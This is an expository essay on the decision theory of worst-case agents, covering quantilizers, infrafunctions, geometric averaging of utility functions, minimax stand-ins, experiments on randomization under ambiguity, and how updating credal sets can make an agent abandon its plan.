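For example, suppose there are four options, all equally likely under ν, with f = 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and let ε be 0.1. The errors on the four options can then add up to at most 0.4. If the agent always takes the option with the highest f, then under the worst g the whole error falls on that option, and the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it tosses a fair coin between the top two, an error of 0.4 on either lowers the expected utility by only 0.2, so the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An even mixture of the top three scores 0.633, and an even mixture of all four scores 0.5.

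The agent does best by tossing the coin. This makes it a quantilizer, because it samples from the top half of ν. If it always chose the option that looks best instead, its score would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, so it has no reason to remove the randomness from its code.

An even mixture of the top k options scores the sum of their utilities, minus 0.4, divided by k. Adding the next option raises the score exactly when its utility is higher than the score so far. The second option's utility of 0.8 is above the first option's score of 0.6, so adding it raises the score to 0.7. The third option's utility is only 0.5, so adding it would lower the score. Uneven mixtures do no better, because the worst g puts the error on whichever option has the most probability.

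The size of ε determines how much the agent randomizes. In this example, the agent always takes the best option when ε is below 0.05, mixes the top two when ε is between 0.05 and 0.2, and mixes the top three when ε is between 0.2 and 0.5. Above 0.5 it samples from all four, which means it imitates ν.

### The Lp Ball Theorem

The calculation above measures the distance between f and g by the average error. Appel's Lp Ball Theorem allows a whole family of distances. For a number p of at least 1, the Lp distance raises the error on each option to the power p, averages the results under ν, and takes the p-th root. For p = ∞, the distance is the largest error on any option to which ν gives positive probability. The theorem says that the worst case over every g within distance ε of f gives the lottery μ the score

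μ(f) − ε · ||dμ/dν||q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With finitely many options, dμ/dν is the ratio r(x) = μ(x)/ν(x), which is how many times as likely x is under the agent's lottery as under the reference distribution. The expression ||r||q is the q-th root of the average of r(x)^q under ν. For q = ∞, it is the largest ratio.

To derive the formula, we write the true utility as g = f − h, where h is the error. Then μ(g) = μ(f) − μ(h), so the worst g is the one that maximizes μ(h). Since μ(x) = ν(x) · r(x), μ(h) is the average of h · r under ν. By Hölder's inequality, this average is at most ||h||p · ||r||q. Since ||h||p is at most ε, μ(g) is at least μ(f) − ε · ||r||q. When p is greater than 1 and finite, an error proportional to r raised to the power q − 1 reaches this bound. For p = 2, the worst error is proportional to r, so it is largest where the agent has departed most from ν. For p = 1, the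 worst error falls entirely on the option with the largest ratio, as in the example.

The formula makes the agent very cautious about options that are rare under ν. If an option looks ten times as good as the best of the four but has a reference probability of 0.001, then with p = 1 and ε = 0.1, choosing it with certainty scores 10 − 0.1 · 1,000 = −90. If ν gives an option no probability at all, g can be arbitrarily low there without adding to the distance, so any lottery that uses the option scores minus infinity.

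Appel also gives the form of the best lottery. It assigns each option x a probability proportional to

ν(x) · max(f(x) − t, 0)^(p − 1)

for some threshold t. In *Infrafunctions Proofs*, Appel proves the formula for the score but says that the form of the best lottery has only a "physics level of rigor". The argument is that, at the best lottery, moving a tiny amount of probability from one option in use to another can't change the score, or else one of the two directions would improve it. Every option in use must therefore have the same marginal value, which is f(x) minus a multiple of r(x)^(q − 1). Setting this equal to t and solving for r(x) gives the expression above.

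For finitely many options and p between 1 and ∞, the missing step follows from standard calculus, because every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum. Averaging the marginal values over the lottery also shows that t equals the lottery's score. The stopping rule from the four-option example therefore holds more generally, and the agent gives no weight to an option that looks worse than the score it can already guarantee.

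### From quantilizing to maximizing

For p = 1, the power p − 1 is 0, so the rule reduces to quantilization: every option above the threshold keeps its reference weight and the rest get zero weight. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, and Vanessa Kosoy had already worked out this case, and Appel's theorem extends it to the other values of p.

For p = 2, an option's weight grows linearly with its excess over the threshold. If two options are equally likely under ν and one exceeds the threshold by three times as much as the other, it gets three times the probability.

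For p = ∞, q is 1 and ||r||1 is the average of μ(x)/ν(x) under ν. This average is 1 for every lottery within the support of ν (the options to which ν gives positive probability), so the agent subtracts the same ε from each of these lotteries. The worst g lowers all the utilities by ε without changing their order, so the agent takes the option in the support with the highest f.

The table gives the scores for the four-option example, still with ε = 0.1.

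| Lottery | Expected f | Score, p = 1 | Score, p = 2 | Score, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option alone | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Top two, evenly | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.759 | 0.8 |
| Top three, evenly | 0.767 | 0.633 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| All four, evenly | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A larger p makes the agent bolder because it gives large errors more weight in the distance, so the error on any one option must be smaller. With ε = 0.1, g can lower the best option by 0.4 when p = 1, by 0.2 when p = 2, and by 0.1 when p = ∞.

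At this ε, the agent with p = 2 takes the best option with probability 1. Raising ε to about 0.224 lowers its threshold to 0.6. The top two options exceed that by 0.4 and 0.2, so it takes them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. At the same ε, the agent with p = 1 mixes the top three options evenly, and the agent with p = ∞ still takes only the best option.

Having a set of utility functions therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will randomize. With ε = 0.1, the agents with p = 2 and p = ∞ both make the same choice as a maximizer of f. For p = ∞ this happens at every ε, at least when all the options are in the support of ν. A designer who wants randomness that survives self-modification has to choose a set that makes randomizing worthwhile. Even for agents that do randomize, there is still the question, covered later, of when one least favourable utility function can replace the whole set.

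### Geometric averages and exchange rates

Some ways of combining utility functions produce infrafunctions although they make no mention of a worst case. One is the geometric average. For two utility functions that are never negative, it scores a lottery by

√(μ(u1) · μ(u2)).

Maximizing this score is the same as maximizing the product of the two expected utilities. This is John Nash's solution for how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement, if each measures its utility from what it would get without one. Appel proves that the geometric average is an infrafunction for any number of non-negative utility functions and any weights. It belongs to a family of averages that runs from the arithmetic average to the minimum, and every member is an infrafunction.

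In the executor's problem, the geometric average gives the fair coin 0.5, the compromise C 0.4, and A or B alone 0. The fair coin is again the best lottery, but the two rules can rank other options differently. A lottery with probability 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B has a worst case of 0.2, so the worst-case rule ranks it well below C. The geometric average ranks the two equally, because the lottery's is √(0.8 · 0.2) = 0.4, the same as C's.

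The geometric average also removes the problem of comparing scales. Multiplying u1 by ten changes the worst-case executor's best lottery, but it multiplies every geometric average by √10, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But the zero points still matter. If we add 1 to u1, the geometric average is highest when B is chosen with certainty.

Appel's proof doesn't show which utility functions are in the corresponding set, but for two functions they are easy to find. For any positive number s, the ordinary average of s · μ(u1) and μ(u2)/s is at least √(μ(u1) · μ(u2)), and when both expected utilities are positive, some s makes the two equal. The geometric average is therefore the worst case over all the utility functions (s · u1 + u2/s)/2. In effect, s sets an exchange rate between the two readings of the will. The executor adds the readings at whatever rate is worst for the lottery, so the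 original units make no difference. The earlier score √(ab) is this average without C.

### Pessimism, surprise and compromise

The worst-case description fits every concave, upper-semicontinuous score, so we can't infer from it why an agent has that score. Maccheroni and Cerreia-Vioglio read it as caution about how to value outcomes. In *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters*, Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues (2026) offer a different motive, people's enjoyment of surprise. In their model, an imaginary forecaster tries to predict the outcome of the agent's lottery, and the agent gains utility from the forecaster's errors.

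One example is a sports fan who gets 1 if the team wins and −1 if it loses, plus the expected squared error of the best forecast of that result. If the team wins with probability p, the fan's expected score is 2p − 1 + 4p(1 − p). A certain win scores 1, while a 0.75 chance of winning scores 1.25, the maximum. The fan wants the team to win but prefers some suspense. Mathematically, the forecaster picks the utility function that is worst for the fan, but this doesn't make the fan a pessimist.

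The same device produces the softmax rule, a common way of randomizing in machine learning. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability for each option, and the agent gains −τ times the logarithm of the probability announced for the option that comes up, where τ is a positive constant. The forecaster's best announcement is the agent's actual lottery. The agent's score is then its expected f plus τ times the entropy of its lottery, a measure of how spread out the lottery is. The highest-scoring lottery gives each option x a probability proportional to exp(f(x)/τ), which is softmax. The forecaster's error has no upper limit here, so the example falls just outside the model of Corrao and his co-authors, but the Fundamental Theorem still covers it because the score is concave and continuous.

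Garrabrant reads concavity as a capacity for compromise. If a 50% chance of getting what you want is worth at least half as much to you as getting it for certain, you can settle a dispute by sharing the chances. He connects the two readings of concavity to two definitions of a convex set. Under the first, a set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, which suggests merging. Under the second, a closed set is convex if it is what remains after a series of straight cuts, which suggests a list of guarantees. Garrabrant is interested in merging and Appel and Kosoy in guarantees, but they arrive at the same mathematical object.

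He favours the geometric average mainly because its result can be used in further bargains. Geometric averaging combines infrafunctions into another infrafunction, which ranks every lottery, whereas Nash's solution takes utility functions and returns only the best lottery. If two heirs merge their preferences and then merge the result with a third heir's, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, they get the same ranking as if all three had merged at once. An arithmetic average can also be repeated in this way, but an heir whose utilities were a million times larger would dominate it. With infinitely many parties, the arithmetic average may not exist, because the utilities can grow faster than the weights shrink. The geometric average still exists if we treat scores that differ only by a positive factor as the same.

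Whether new information could remove an agent's reason to randomize depends on what that reason is. If an executor tosses a coin to hedge between two readings of a will, finding a letter that settled the will's meaning would make the coin unnecessary. Two heirs who toss a coin because they want different things would still disagree after reading the letter.

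## When one utility function can stand in for the worst case

On a single problem, one utility function can often replace the whole set. The executor's fair coin between A and B is one of the best lotteries under the average of u1 and u2, which gives A and B 0.5 each and C 0.4. Someone who saw only this decision could think the executor maximizes that average. The same is true of nearly every worst-case agent, and some economists conclude that you can't tell from an agent's choices whether it follows the worst-case rule.

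### The least favourable utility function

We can treat the worst-case rule as a game against an imaginary opponent. The agent picks a lottery, and the opponent picks a utility function from the set, or a weighted average of several, to make the agent's expected utility as low as possible. If the agent picks first, it can guarantee the worst-case expected utility of its best lottery. It does at least as well picking second, because it can fit its lottery to the opponent's choice. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann first proved in 1928, gives conditions under which the order makes no difference to the agent's expected utility.

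Suppose the executor's opponent picks first and puts weight w on u1 and 1 − w on u2. Then A is worth w, B is worth 1 − w and C is worth 0.4, and the executor takes whichever is highest. The opponent does best with w = 1/2, so the average of u1 and u2 is the least favourable utility function. It holds the executor to 0.5, which is also the fair coin's worst-case score, so the order in which they pick makes no difference here.

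When the two orders give the same value v, the worst-case agent's lottery is a best reply to the least favourable function. The agent's lottery has an expected utility of at least v under every function in the set, and no lottery has an expected utility above v under the least favourable function. The agent's lottery therefore achieves the maximum, v, under that function.

The weights can be found by plotting each lottery as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under u1 and u2. A is at (1, 0), B is at (0, 1), C is at (0.4, 0.4), and their mixtures fill the triangle between them. No point in the triangle has both coordinates above 0.5. The triangle and the region where both coordinates exceed 0.5 are convex, so a straight line separates them. That line is x + y = 1, and its equal coefficients give u1 and u2 equal weights. Neither weight can be negative, because the region extends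 without limit upwards and to the right, and a line with one negative coefficient would cut through it.

The quantilizer with four equally likely options also has a least favourable function. With p = 1 and ε = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses between the top two options with equal probability and scores 0.7. Its least favourable function gives the four options 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. It lowers the first option by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, which makes them tie and uses all of the permitted error of 0.4.

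The agent with p = 2 did not randomize at the same ε because the worst error it allows lowers the best option's utility from 1 to 0.8, which still ties for the highest. An agent doesn't need to randomize if some option remains among the best under the utility function that is worst for that option.

### Why the theorem needs compactness

Suppose an agent must name a whole number, and its set contains the utility functions u1, u2, u3 and so on, where un is 1 for numbers above n and 0 for the rest. Any lottery over whole numbers has almost all its probability below some large n, so its worst-case score is 0. But if the opponent first picks a utility function or an average of them, the agent can name a number large enough to score as close to 1 as it likes. The score depends on who picks first, so no average of the utility functions can stand in for the set.

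The theorem fails because the agent can always name a larger number, and the sequence of larger and larger numbers never approaches an available option. If we add an option "infinity" that counts as larger than every n, the set of options becomes compact, and choosing infinity scores 1 in either order. Appel's definition requires a compact set of options, so for an infrafunction the two orders always give the same value.

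The opponent may still have no least favourable function to pick, because utilities have no upper limit. With finitely many options, one exists if the set of utility functions is closed, convex and bounded. An infrafunction's full set is never bounded, but it always contains a least favourable function if every lottery is available. This is because the set includes every continuous function that gives each lottery an expected utility at least as high as that lottery's score. If the best lottery scores v, the set therefore includes the constant function that gives every option v, and no lottery gets more than v under that function.

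On one problem with every lottery available, a constant utility function can always stand in for the worst case. Collapse on one problem is therefore a very weak claim, because an agent that is indifferent between all options could choose any of them. The average of u1 and u2 is more informative because it excludes C.

### Ties and menus

Suppose we replace the executor with a stand-in that maximizes the average of u1 and u2. The stand-in rates A, B and every lottery between them at 0.5. If it breaks the tie by choosing A, the executor scores the result at 0. If it chooses A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise, the executor scores that at 0.2. The executor gives 0.5 only to a fair coin flip between A and B, which the stand-in has no reason to choose over the other options.

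Adjusting the utility function can't fix this. An expected utility maximizer mixes only options that tie for best, so a function that broke the tie would rank A or B above the coin. The executor therefore has no reason to install the stand-in as its successor, unless perhaps the stand-in needed far fewer resources to run.

The stand-in does worse still when the menu changes. If only A and C are available, the executor takes C, but the stand-in takes A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. We could choose a different stand-in for this menu, but no single average works for every menu:

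| Menu, including lotteries | Executor's choice | Weights on u1 for which this choice is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Fair coin between A and B | Exactly 0.5 |
| A and C | C | 0 to 0.4 |
| B and C | C | 0.6 to 1 |

Utility functions that are not averages of u1 and u2 don't help either. The coin's expected utility is the average of u(A) and u(B), so if both are below u(C), the coin's expected utility is too.

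This argument relies on strict preferences. If u only has to permit the executor's three choices, it can do so, but only by rating all three options as equal. An observer can test for this indifference by adding a small bonus, say 0.01, to A's value on both readings. If the executor still takes C, it isn't indifferent between A and C.

### The case for collapse

The opposing case comes from a statistics paper, *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947), which studied procedures whose expected loss depends on an unknown quantity. A Bayes solution is a procedure that minimizes expected loss under some probability distribution for that quantity. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well for every value of the quantity.

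The executor's triangle shows why, with the two readings of the will in place of the values of the unknown quantity. The lotteries that no other lottery beats on both readings lie along the edge from A to B. That edge is part of the line x + y = 1, where x and y have equal coefficients, so each reading gets a probability of 1/2. C is off the edge because the fair coin is worth more than C on both readings.

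This reasoning applies to any agent that never takes a lottery when another available lottery is better under every utility function, whether or not the agent uses the worst-case rule. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, calls someone who follows Wald's approach a Waldian. A Waldian's preferences may violate expected utility theory, but Kuzmics argues that she always chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, even when she uses the worst-case rule.

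*Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* (Kuzmics 2012), an earlier version of the argument, covers collections of choices as well as single ones. Despite appearances, this is consistent with the three menus above if the agent makes one plan for the whole collection.

Suppose the executor must state in advance whether it would choose A or C, and whether it would choose B or C, and a fair coin will decide which choice takes effect. If it considers the menus separately, it chooses C both times and gets 0.4. If it considers them together, it can choose A from the first and B from the second, which is worth 0.5 under either u1 or u2, so the worst-case rule applied to the whole plan selects A and B. An agent that maximizes the average of u1 and u2 would make the same choices.

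In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) reach a similar conclusion about traders who dislike unclear odds, a trait economists have used to explain several puzzles in asset markets. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that if these traders can place limit orders (instructions to trade only at a stated price or better), all their investment behaviour matches that of expected utility maximizers with the same attitude to risk.

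### What an observer can detect

Suppose a worst-case agent can randomize without penalty and commit itself to the result. An observer who sees only its choice on one problem, or its plan for one series of problems, can't rule out that it maximizes expected utility. Watching it choose from several menus can rule this out, provided the agent treats each menu as a separate problem.

A single menu is also enough if the coin is unavailable or tossing it lowers utility. With no coin, the executor takes C from A, B and C. If tossing the coin lowers its utility by 0.01 under both u1 and u2, the executor still tosses it and gets 0.49. But under any average of u1 and u2, the better of A and B is worth at least 0.5, so a maximizer of that average would neither take C nor toss the coin. The observer has to know u1 and u2 to rule out such a maximizer, because otherwise the executor might like C best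 or enjoy tossing coins.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested how much having a coin to toss changes people's choices. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Each subject bet on white, green or yellow. An expected utility maximizer never bets on white, because it must assign at least one of green and yellow a probability of 50% or more. A worst-case agent without a coin bets on white, but with a coin it can choose randomly between green and yellow and win with a probability of exactly 50%, whatever the second urn contains. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out this hedge in 1961.

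Some subjects could choose the hedge as a fourth bet, and the experimenters carried it out for them. Before betting, some subjects also watched two videos, one explaining the hedge and the other stressing that the odds remain unknown once the coin has landed. The table shows how many bet on white.

| | No coin on offer | Coin on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 45% | 37% |
| After both videos | 58% | 23% |

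With standard instructions, the coin made no significant difference. After the videos it made a large difference, but Kuzmics and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. The groups had only 54 to 60 members each, and the rise from 45% to 58% could be chance. The 23% who still bet on white when the coin was available fit neither expected utility nor the worst-case rule.

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, found the same effect when subjects made several choices. Subjects bet on the colour of a chip drawn from either a bag with one red and one blue chip or a bag of unknown composition that paid slightly more. About half of those who made only one such choice took the known bag. Other subjects chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and a die roll decided which bet counted. Only 25% to 29% of these subjects showed a strict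 dislike of unclear odds. Taking the unknown bag both times guarantees a 50% chance of the larger prize, just as naming A and B guarantees the executor 0.5. About half of the subjects who disliked unclear odds therefore seem to have treated the two choices as one plan, and the rest seem to have treated them separately.

So whether a worst-case agent looks like an expected utility maximizer depends on how it groups its choices.

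### Before or after the coin lands

The coin helps the executor only if the imaginary opponent has to pick a utility function before the toss. An opponent who could wait for the result would pick u2 if the coin selected A and u1 if it selected B. The coin would then score 0, and C would be the best choice with a score of 0.4.

With a late opponent, who picks after the lottery has selected an option, a worst-case agent becomes an expected utility maximizer on every problem. Let m(x) be the lowest utility that any function in the set gives to option x. A lottery's score is then the expected value of m. For the executor, m is 0 for A and B and 0.4 for C. For the quantilizer in the four-option example, m is 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, so the quantilizer stops randomizing and always takes the first option.

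Infrafunctions rule this out by definition because they take the worst case of the lottery as a whole. The usual models in economics make a similar assumption. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2014), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, describe how a random choice of action gives a lottery over consequences in each state of the world. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that the classic framework resolves the state before the randomizing device, and they study the reverse order.

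Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, treats both ways of assessing a coin toss as legitimate. An agent can ask what the toss is worth in each state of the world, or what each face of the coin leaves it with. Saito's model gives weight δ to the first assessment and 1 − δ to the second, where δ measures how far the agent believes that randomizing removes its uncertainty. If we apply this to the executor, the coin scores 0.5δ and beats C only when δ is above 0.8.

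*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) instead divides the uncertainty into two parts. Nature selects a set of probability distributions before the agent moves, then a distribution from that set afterwards. Randomizing may then remove only some of the uncertainty. Suppose the executor believes that the weight on u1 will be either between 0.6 and 1 or between 0 and 0.4. Nature has already settled which range applies, but it will pick the exact weight after the coin lands. In the first range, A is worth at least 0.6 and B may be worth as little as 0, so the coin scores their average, 0.3. In the second range, A and B are reversed and the coin still scores 0.3. The coin is better than either option alone but worse than C.

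Baillon and colleagues found that their subjects behaved much the same whether the die roll came before or after the draw from the bags. In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the roll. Under the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, this should have made the hedge useless, but subjects still showed much less dislike of unclear odds than when they made a single choice. These results describe how people choose, so they can't establish which timing an agent ought to assume.

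The early timing seems right for the executor, because the author of the will is dead and what she meant can't depend on how a coin lands. The same holds for an agent whose utility function contains its errors before the agent acts. The late timing would be right if a disappointed heir could wait to see where the money went, then persuade a court to adopt the reading under which that choice was wrong. A designer therefore has to ask whether anything that affects the value of an option can respond to the result of the randomization.

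### When a random decision strictly helps

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, studied when randomizing is strictly better than the best deterministic decision. They assess decisions with risk measures, which assign a number to how undesirable each uncertain payoff is. When the odds are known, randomizing never helps if the measure is mixture-quasiconcave, meaning that a random mixture of two payoffs is always at least as risky as the less risky of the two. Expected loss and many measures that banks use meet this condition.

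When the odds are unclear, randomizing can help under almost any measure that takes the worst case over a set of distributions. Delage and colleagues prove that if such a measure meets a mild continuity condition, and some quantity could follow any bounded distribution, there is a problem in which a random decision is strictly better. Their proof uses an urn with K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if it has that colour and winning $1 otherwise. Whatever colour the player names, every ball might have it, so the worst case is a certain loss of $1. A player who picks the colour at random loses with probability 1/K, whatever the urn holds. With ten colours, the expected gain is 80 cents.

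In a more practical example, a manager must choose one of five projects whose chances of success are unclear. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of about $217,000, compared with about $555,000 for a suitable lottery over the other four.

In both problems, the decision maker must choose one option from a list. Delage and colleagues show that randomizing gives no advantage, even when the odds are unclear, if the risk measure is convex and the available decisions form a convex set, meaning that any two can be blended into a third. Suppose the executor could spend half the bequest on A and half on B, and that half of each were worth 0.5 on the reading that favours it. The split would then be worth 0.5 on both readings, the same as the coin toss. It would keep that value even against a late opponent, who would have no toss to wait for.

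Without a split, the executor has to act on the toss after seeing the result. Delage and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a manager who minimizes a risk measure that combines a project's average return with its shortfalls below that average. The manager's best lottery over projects has a risk of −0.054. Once the die has landed, the selected project has a risk of 0.15 and another project has a risk of 0.05, so the manager has a reason to switch. They suggest letting a third party carry out the result, signing a contract with heavy penalties for deviating, or announcing the plan publicly. They also accept that someone might reject any criterion that creates this problem.

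Saito cites a result by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey that a dynamically consistent agent has no preference for randomization. To be an exception, the executor would have to rank A above C once the coin has selected A, even though it ranked C above A before the toss and has learned nothing new about what the will means.

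## How evidence can turn a worst-case agent against its own plan

An agent may learn something relevant to its choice, unlike the executor after the toss. It can still turn against its plan, because the obvious way to update a credal set discards information the plan depended on.

### One urn and one piece of news

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. The agent then bets on red or black. The bet pays 1 if it matches the ball's color or if the ball is yellow, and 0 otherwise.

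The agent's credal set contains one distribution for each probability p of black from 0 to 2/3. Every distribution gives red a probability of 1/3 and yellow a probability of 2/3 − p. The agent wins on yellow whichever color it bets on, so the bet matters only if the ball is not yellow. The plan "black if not yellow" wins on black and yellow, with probability 2/3 in every distribution. The plan "red if not yellow" wins on red and yellow, with probability 1 − p, which falls to 1/3 if the urn has no yellow balls. The worst-case rule therefore selects "black if not yellow".

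The agent now learns that the ball is not yellow. Suppose it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, which economists call prior-by-prior updating. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which ranges from 1/3, if there are no yellow balls, to 1, if there are no black ones. The worst case is therefore 1/3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on black, so the agent bets on red. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) finds the same reversal in a panel of climate scientists who know the probability that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, but not how the remaining probability divides between medium and high.

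Separate updating loses how much the yellow branch was worth under each distribution and how probable the news was under each. If the urn has no black balls, it has sixty yellow ones, so the black plan still wins two times in three. Separate updating also counts both distributions equally afterward, even though "not yellow" was certain if the urn has no yellow balls and had a probability of only 1/3 if it has sixty.

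Giving the agent a coin doesn't help. After the news, a fair toss between red and black wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn holds, so the agent would rather toss than bet on red. But the plan "toss if not yellow" has a worst-case probability of winning of 1/2 when judged from the start, which is still below 2/3.

### Paying not to know

Without a coin, an agent that foresees its switch to red values its position at 1/3. If it had to bet without hearing the news, it would choose black and get 2/3. It would therefore pay any fee below 1/3 to avoid hearing the news. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that an agent is averse to information in this way whenever its later choices differ from the ones it wanted at the start.

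An expected utility maximizer never pays to avoid this kind of information, because it can ignore the news. The worst-case agent could also ignore it, but foresees that it won't. It is therefore not reflectively stable, and would pay as much to rewrite itself to bet on black after the news as it would to avoid the news. The rewrite only has to change how the agent updates, and can keep both the credal set and the worst-case rule.

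*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which the agent changes its mind whatever it observes. In a rain-forecast version, the agent knows that the chance of rain is 2/3. Before predicting, it will see a dial that reads 0 or 1, but it doesn't know how the dial relates to rain. Its best plan is to ignore the dial and predict rain, which is right with probability 2/3. But its credal set includes distributions in which a reading of 0 guarantees rain and others in which it rules rain out, and the same is true of a reading of 1. After either reading, updating each distribution separately spreads the probability of rain over the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect statisticians call dilation. The agent's best worst-case choice is then to toss a coin, which is right only half the time.

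### Two games with the same ending

Suppose we change the urn game so that a yellow ball pays 0 whichever bet the agent makes. The agent now plans to bet on red, because its worst-case expected payoff is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. This is the choice between red and black in Ellsberg's urn. The first game matches Ellsberg's other choice, between "not red" and "not black".

Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the rest of the game is the same under either rule. A bet on red pays 1 if the ball is red, and a bet on black pays 1 if it is black. Hanany and Klibanoff use a pair of games like this to show that an agent which considers only what can still happen must bet the same way in both, so it can't carry out both plans. For the agent to keep its plans, either one of its original choices must change or the yellow branch, now impossible, must affect the later bet.

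### Enlarging the set until the plan changes

In 2003, Epstein and Schneider changed the original choices by introducing a condition on credal sets called rectangularity. A new distribution can be built by taking the probabilities of the observations from one member of the set and, for each observation, the updated probabilities from any member, possibly a different one each time. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution built this way.

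With a rectangular set, the worst case for a whole plan combines the worst case after each observation with the worst probabilities for the observations. Improving what the agent does after one observation therefore can't make the whole plan worse. Grünwald and Halpern prove that any policy that is best after separate updating was also among the best at the start. The converse also holds if every member of the set gives every observation a positive probability.

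*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) extends the condition to agents whose scores need not come from a credal set. Scoring a plan in one go must give the same result as scoring what follows each observation and then scoring those scores. The black plan fails this test with the original credal set. It scores 2/3 in one go, but in two stages it scores 1 after "yellow" and 0 after "not yellow". Its final score is then 0, because the credal set allows "not yellow" to have probability 1.

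The urn's credal set isn't rectangular. Under one member, there are no yellow balls, so the ball is certain not to be yellow. Under another, there are no black balls, so a ball that isn't yellow must be red. A rectangular set would also have to include the combination of these two certainties, which implies that all ninety balls are red, and the agent knows that is false.

Adding every such combination produces the rectangular hull, in which the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. The agent therefore no longer knows that there are 30 red balls or that black and yellow total 60. The black plan's worst case is 0, because every ball might be red, and the red plan's is still 1/3. The agent bets on red from the start and never changes its mind, but only because it has given up the plan that guaranteed 2/3.

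The hull can even reverse a preference between bets with known odds. Bastianello and colleagues compare a bet on red, which wins with probability 1/3, with a bet on "not red", which wins with probability 2/3. Over the hull, the worst-case probability of winning is 1/9 for red and 0 for "not red", so the agent prefers red, even though it knew that red was half as likely to win.

They accept this result. They treat the members of the set as experts and show that the hull is the largest panel that keeps both the original opinions about each observation's chances and the original updated opinions. Listening to a single expert instead would require an objective way to pick the best one. Using the larger panel makes sense when the original experts might all be wrong, but it makes less sense for someone who has counted the red balls, because many of the added experts contradict the count.

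Rectangular sets fit some problems well. If an agent draws from a new urn every day, and a different stranger fills each one, then the agent learns nothing about Tuesday's urn from Monday's. Any belief about one can go with any belief about the other, so combining them discards no information.

### When separate updating is harmless

An agent can end up using the rectangular hull without deciding to. Lim (2026) proves in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that updating each distribution separately is equivalent to taking the worst case over that hull, at least when the probability of each observation is the same under every original distribution.

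In a simplified version of Lim's example, an official must decide whether to approve a policy. A study will reveal the policy's effect on one population, which is equally likely to be −2 or 2. The effect on the population the official cares about may differ from this by up to 1, but the official is confident that its expected value is 0. Approving the policy whatever the study finds therefore scores 0.

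Now suppose the official updates each distribution separately. After a bad result, the worst expected effect is −3, and after a good result it is 1. These average to −1, so the prospect of evidence alone lowers the decision's value by one point. The two worst cases come from incompatible beliefs, because a distribution that gives −3 after a bad result must give 3 after a good one to keep the overall expectation at 0.

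Lim's main theorem identifies the sets for which this never happens. When possibilities that would produce the same data are grouped together, the credal set must fix the probability of each group. It must also allow any permitted distribution within one group to be combined with any permitted distribution within another. The official's set fails the second condition because the average must be 0, so the distribution within one group limits the distribution within the other.

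The urn's credal set has the right form if the agent is going to learn whether the ball is red. The groups are then red, with probability 1/3, and black-or-yellow, with probability 2/3, and any split within the second group is allowed. Separate updating adds no new beliefs, so the agent keeps its plan. Learning whether the ball is yellow causes trouble because it separates yellow from black, and the agent knows only their combined probability. Lim's theorem doesn't cover this news, because the distributions disagree about its chance, but the hull still adds beliefs that the agent had excluded.

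Lim concludes that statisticians should update each distribution separately only when their set has this form. For such sets, better data never lowers the average worst-case score the agent expects to have after seeing it, so an agent that judged information by that average would have no reason to avoid better data. Its choices may still differ from its original plan when the data identifies the groups imperfectly, and Lim accepts this as extra caution.

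### Two bookies

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by treating the credal set as the options open to a bookie who wants the agent to lose. The bookie picks a distribution before the agent observes anything in the first game, and after the observation in the second. They prove that the policy that looks best at the start is an equilibrium strategy in the first game, and the policy that looks best once the agent has updated each distribution separately is an equilibrium strategy in the second.

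An early bookie must fix the urn's contents before the draw. Replacing black balls with yellow ones makes a bet on black less likely to win, but the agent is also paid when the ball is yellow. These effects cancel, so the plan to bet on black gets 2/3 whatever the bookie does. A late bookie waits until yellow balls can no longer pay the agent, then chooses the urn with no black balls, so betting on black gets 0 and betting on red gets at least 1/3.

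The agent's plan is correct against the early bookie, and its later bet is correct against the late one. Its mistake is planning for the early game and then playing the late one. Information can also hurt the agent, because in the late game the bookie hears the news too and may be able to make more use of it than the agent can.

The agent also learns something about an early bookie from the news, because "not yellow" is three times as likely from an urn with no yellow balls as from an urn with sixty. It can't draw such a conclusion about a late bookie, who hasn't chosen yet. Grünwald and Halpern observe that an agent facing a late bookie with the original set knows as much as one facing an early bookie with the rectangular hull.

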